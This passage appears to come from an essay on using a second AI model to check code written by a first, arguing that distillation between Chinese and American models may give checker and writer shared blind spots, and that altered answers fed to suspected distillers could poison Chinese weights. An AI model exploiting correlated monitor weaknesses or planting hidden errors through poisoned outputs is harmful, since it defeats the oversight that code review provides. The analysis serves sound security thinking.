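Some firms have their main model write the code and a second model check it, on the theory that two developers are unlikely to have planted the same flaw. This is sensible, especially if the checking model runs offline, where Chinese weights carry little extra risk. But a Chinese model and an American one may still share weaknesses. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others trained on the output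 of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If so, Moonshot's Kimi may have learned to overlook some of the same mistakes as Claude. And if American developers follow the agencies' advice and feed altered answers to suspected distillers, some of the resulting errors could end up in Chinese weights, where neither the Chinese developer nor the American adopter would know to look for them.
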